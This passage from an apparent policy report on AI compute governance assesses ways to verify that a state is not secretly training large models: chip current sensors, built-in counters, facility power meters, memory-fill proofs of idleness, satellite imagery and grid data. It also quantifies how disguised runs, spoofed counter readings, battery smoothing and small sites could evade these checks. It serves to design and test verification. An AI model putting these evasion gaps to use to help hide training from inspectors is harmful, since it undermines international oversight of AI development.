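A state may object to such sensors, because other researchers have used a chip's emissions to reconstruct the design of the model it was running. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in 256. Slower sensors might therefore still detect training while revealing less about the model, though somebody would have to test how much less.

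Chips also have built-in counters that measure their activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training runs that used several chips, which are easier to detect because the chips have to exchange data. It caught 43–87% of runs with the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

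The method wrongly flagged 3.06% of honest work. At that rate, about 3,060 chips in the example fleet would be wrongly flagged at any moment, three times as many as a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters, and could make it report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs protected counters, signed readings and a secured monitoring program, none of which a verifier can assume today.

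A meter can measure a whole building's power use without access to the chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and power dips by around 30% during each exchange. Kimpson and colleagues' facility-level study used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches to track this rhythm as it drifts. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

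| Measurement | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, detector fitted to permitted work | One GPU | At least 99.9% of stretches flagged | Also at least 99.9% | Verifier |
| Current, three-way classifier | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Verifier |
| Built-in counters | Nine models of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% | Operator |
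| Facility meter | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of five-minute stretches | 87% of runs within a day | Verifier |

The main weakness of the facility result is that it comes from simulation. Batch inference and a chip's own power control can also produce regular power patterns, so a verifier would have to learn what is normal for each building. Training always made up at least a fifth of the AI load in the simulations. A 10²⁵ FLOP run spread over a month takes 9.6% of the example fleet, which is below the simulated range, so one meter for the whole fleet might miss it. Separate meters for each hall of 10,000 chips would detect the run if it were concentrated in one hall.

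Disguising a training run from the sensors takes extra compute. The disguise that best evaded the facility meter needed 93% more compute to reach the same result in a small experiment. With that much extra compute, a 10²⁵ run in the example fleet would take 13.4 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, which would put the same run at between 9.7 and 22.6 million. The token balance has a typical error of about 9 million chip-hours, so it might miss an undisguised run but detect the same run once the state had disguised it from the sensors.

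### Proving that chips were idle

The simplest way to prove that chips are idle is to cut their power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching hardware off, and continuously verifying that it stays off, as the fallback wherever monitoring leaves doubt. An inspector could seal the breaker, much as nuclear inspectors seal a tank, and a meter would show no current. The drawback is commercial, since the operator can't use those chips when demand suddenly rises.

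Hidden work is harder to rule out on a chip that is switched on and waiting. Setting h to zero in the formula above gives the amount of hidden work the chip could do while its total energy use still looked idle. On the A100, that is 26% of capacity for the least energy-intensive arithmetic and about 5% for work like the transformer layers. A low reading therefore limits hidden training but does not rule it out.

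The state could also prove idleness by filling a chip's memory with data of the verifier's choosing, which leaves no room for a model. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post by the verification-hardware developer amodo, describes how this works:

1. The verifier sends a short random key.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each of which depends on earlier ones, and writes them over all its memory.
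3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Recalculating a missing value would take longer than that, so a correct answer in time means that the machine had stored it.

An early estimate was that filling 130 gibibytes of memory would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel cut the estimate to 43 minutes, even for a compute tray of Nvidia's much larger GB200 system. amodo scaled up the 43-minute figure from tests on H200 hardware, and the figure excludes the time for asking questions.

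Disks are the slowest part to wipe. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day. The verifier can't ignore the disks, because the state could store the verifier's data there and use the memory for something else. For the same reason, the machine has to fill all its memory and disks at once, possibly including the memory in network switches. amodo expects that less than one gibibyte per system will be impossible to wipe, which is room for about a billion 8-bit weights.

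To show that a chip stayed idle, the state would leave the data in place while the verifier repeated the questions at random times. If a company freed whole servers for eight hours a night, filling their memory would take about 9% of that time, provided the disks were disconnected or elsewhere. The table applies these proofs to the ordinary idle time in the example fleet, using the central estimates of occupancy.

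| Reason for idleness | Chip-hours a month | Most suitable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet installed or powered | 5.8 million | Seals, and no electricity supply |
| Under repair or in reserve | 6.6 million | Power off, or filled memory |
| Quiet hours on busy services | 8.8 million | Power off or filled memory, if whole servers are free |
| Holding rarely used models | 8.2 million | Current sensors and request logs |

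Neither strong proof works for the chips in the last row, because they have to stay on with a model in memory. At 40% MFU, their 8.2 million chip-hours would be enough for 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. If meters showed only idle power in those hours, and the A100's 5% figure also applied to the fleet's chips, that would drop to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

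### Satellite images and grid data

Sensors cover only the data centres the verifier knows about, so someone also has to look for others. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their main methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

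Epoch AI has catalogued large data centres by collecting candidates from public sources and confirming them with permits, company documents and satellite images. Its list covers only 15% of the world's frontier chips, but the project looked only for big, visible sites and used no inspectors or secret intelligence.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month on 10,000 of the example's chips, and satellites would probably find a site that large. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a month on about 1,000 chips. A site that small draws around a megawatt, well below what satellites reliably detect.

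Electricity records can also give a rough check on a known site's occupancy. If idle chips draw 17–26% of full power, as the A100 did, and a site averages 60% of its full load, its chips were busy 46–52% of the time. The real uncertainty is wider, since cooling varies with the weather and chips draw less than full power while generating answers. Still, a state that declared 80% occupancy there would need to explain the difference.

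Billing data is too slow to show training's one-second power swings, but the equipment that protects the grid may record them, because grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem. Operators also encourage data centres to smooth their load, for instance with batteries, so a site could look steady from outside for an innocent reason. The verifier would then have to meter the power between the battery and the chips, or meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training it hides.
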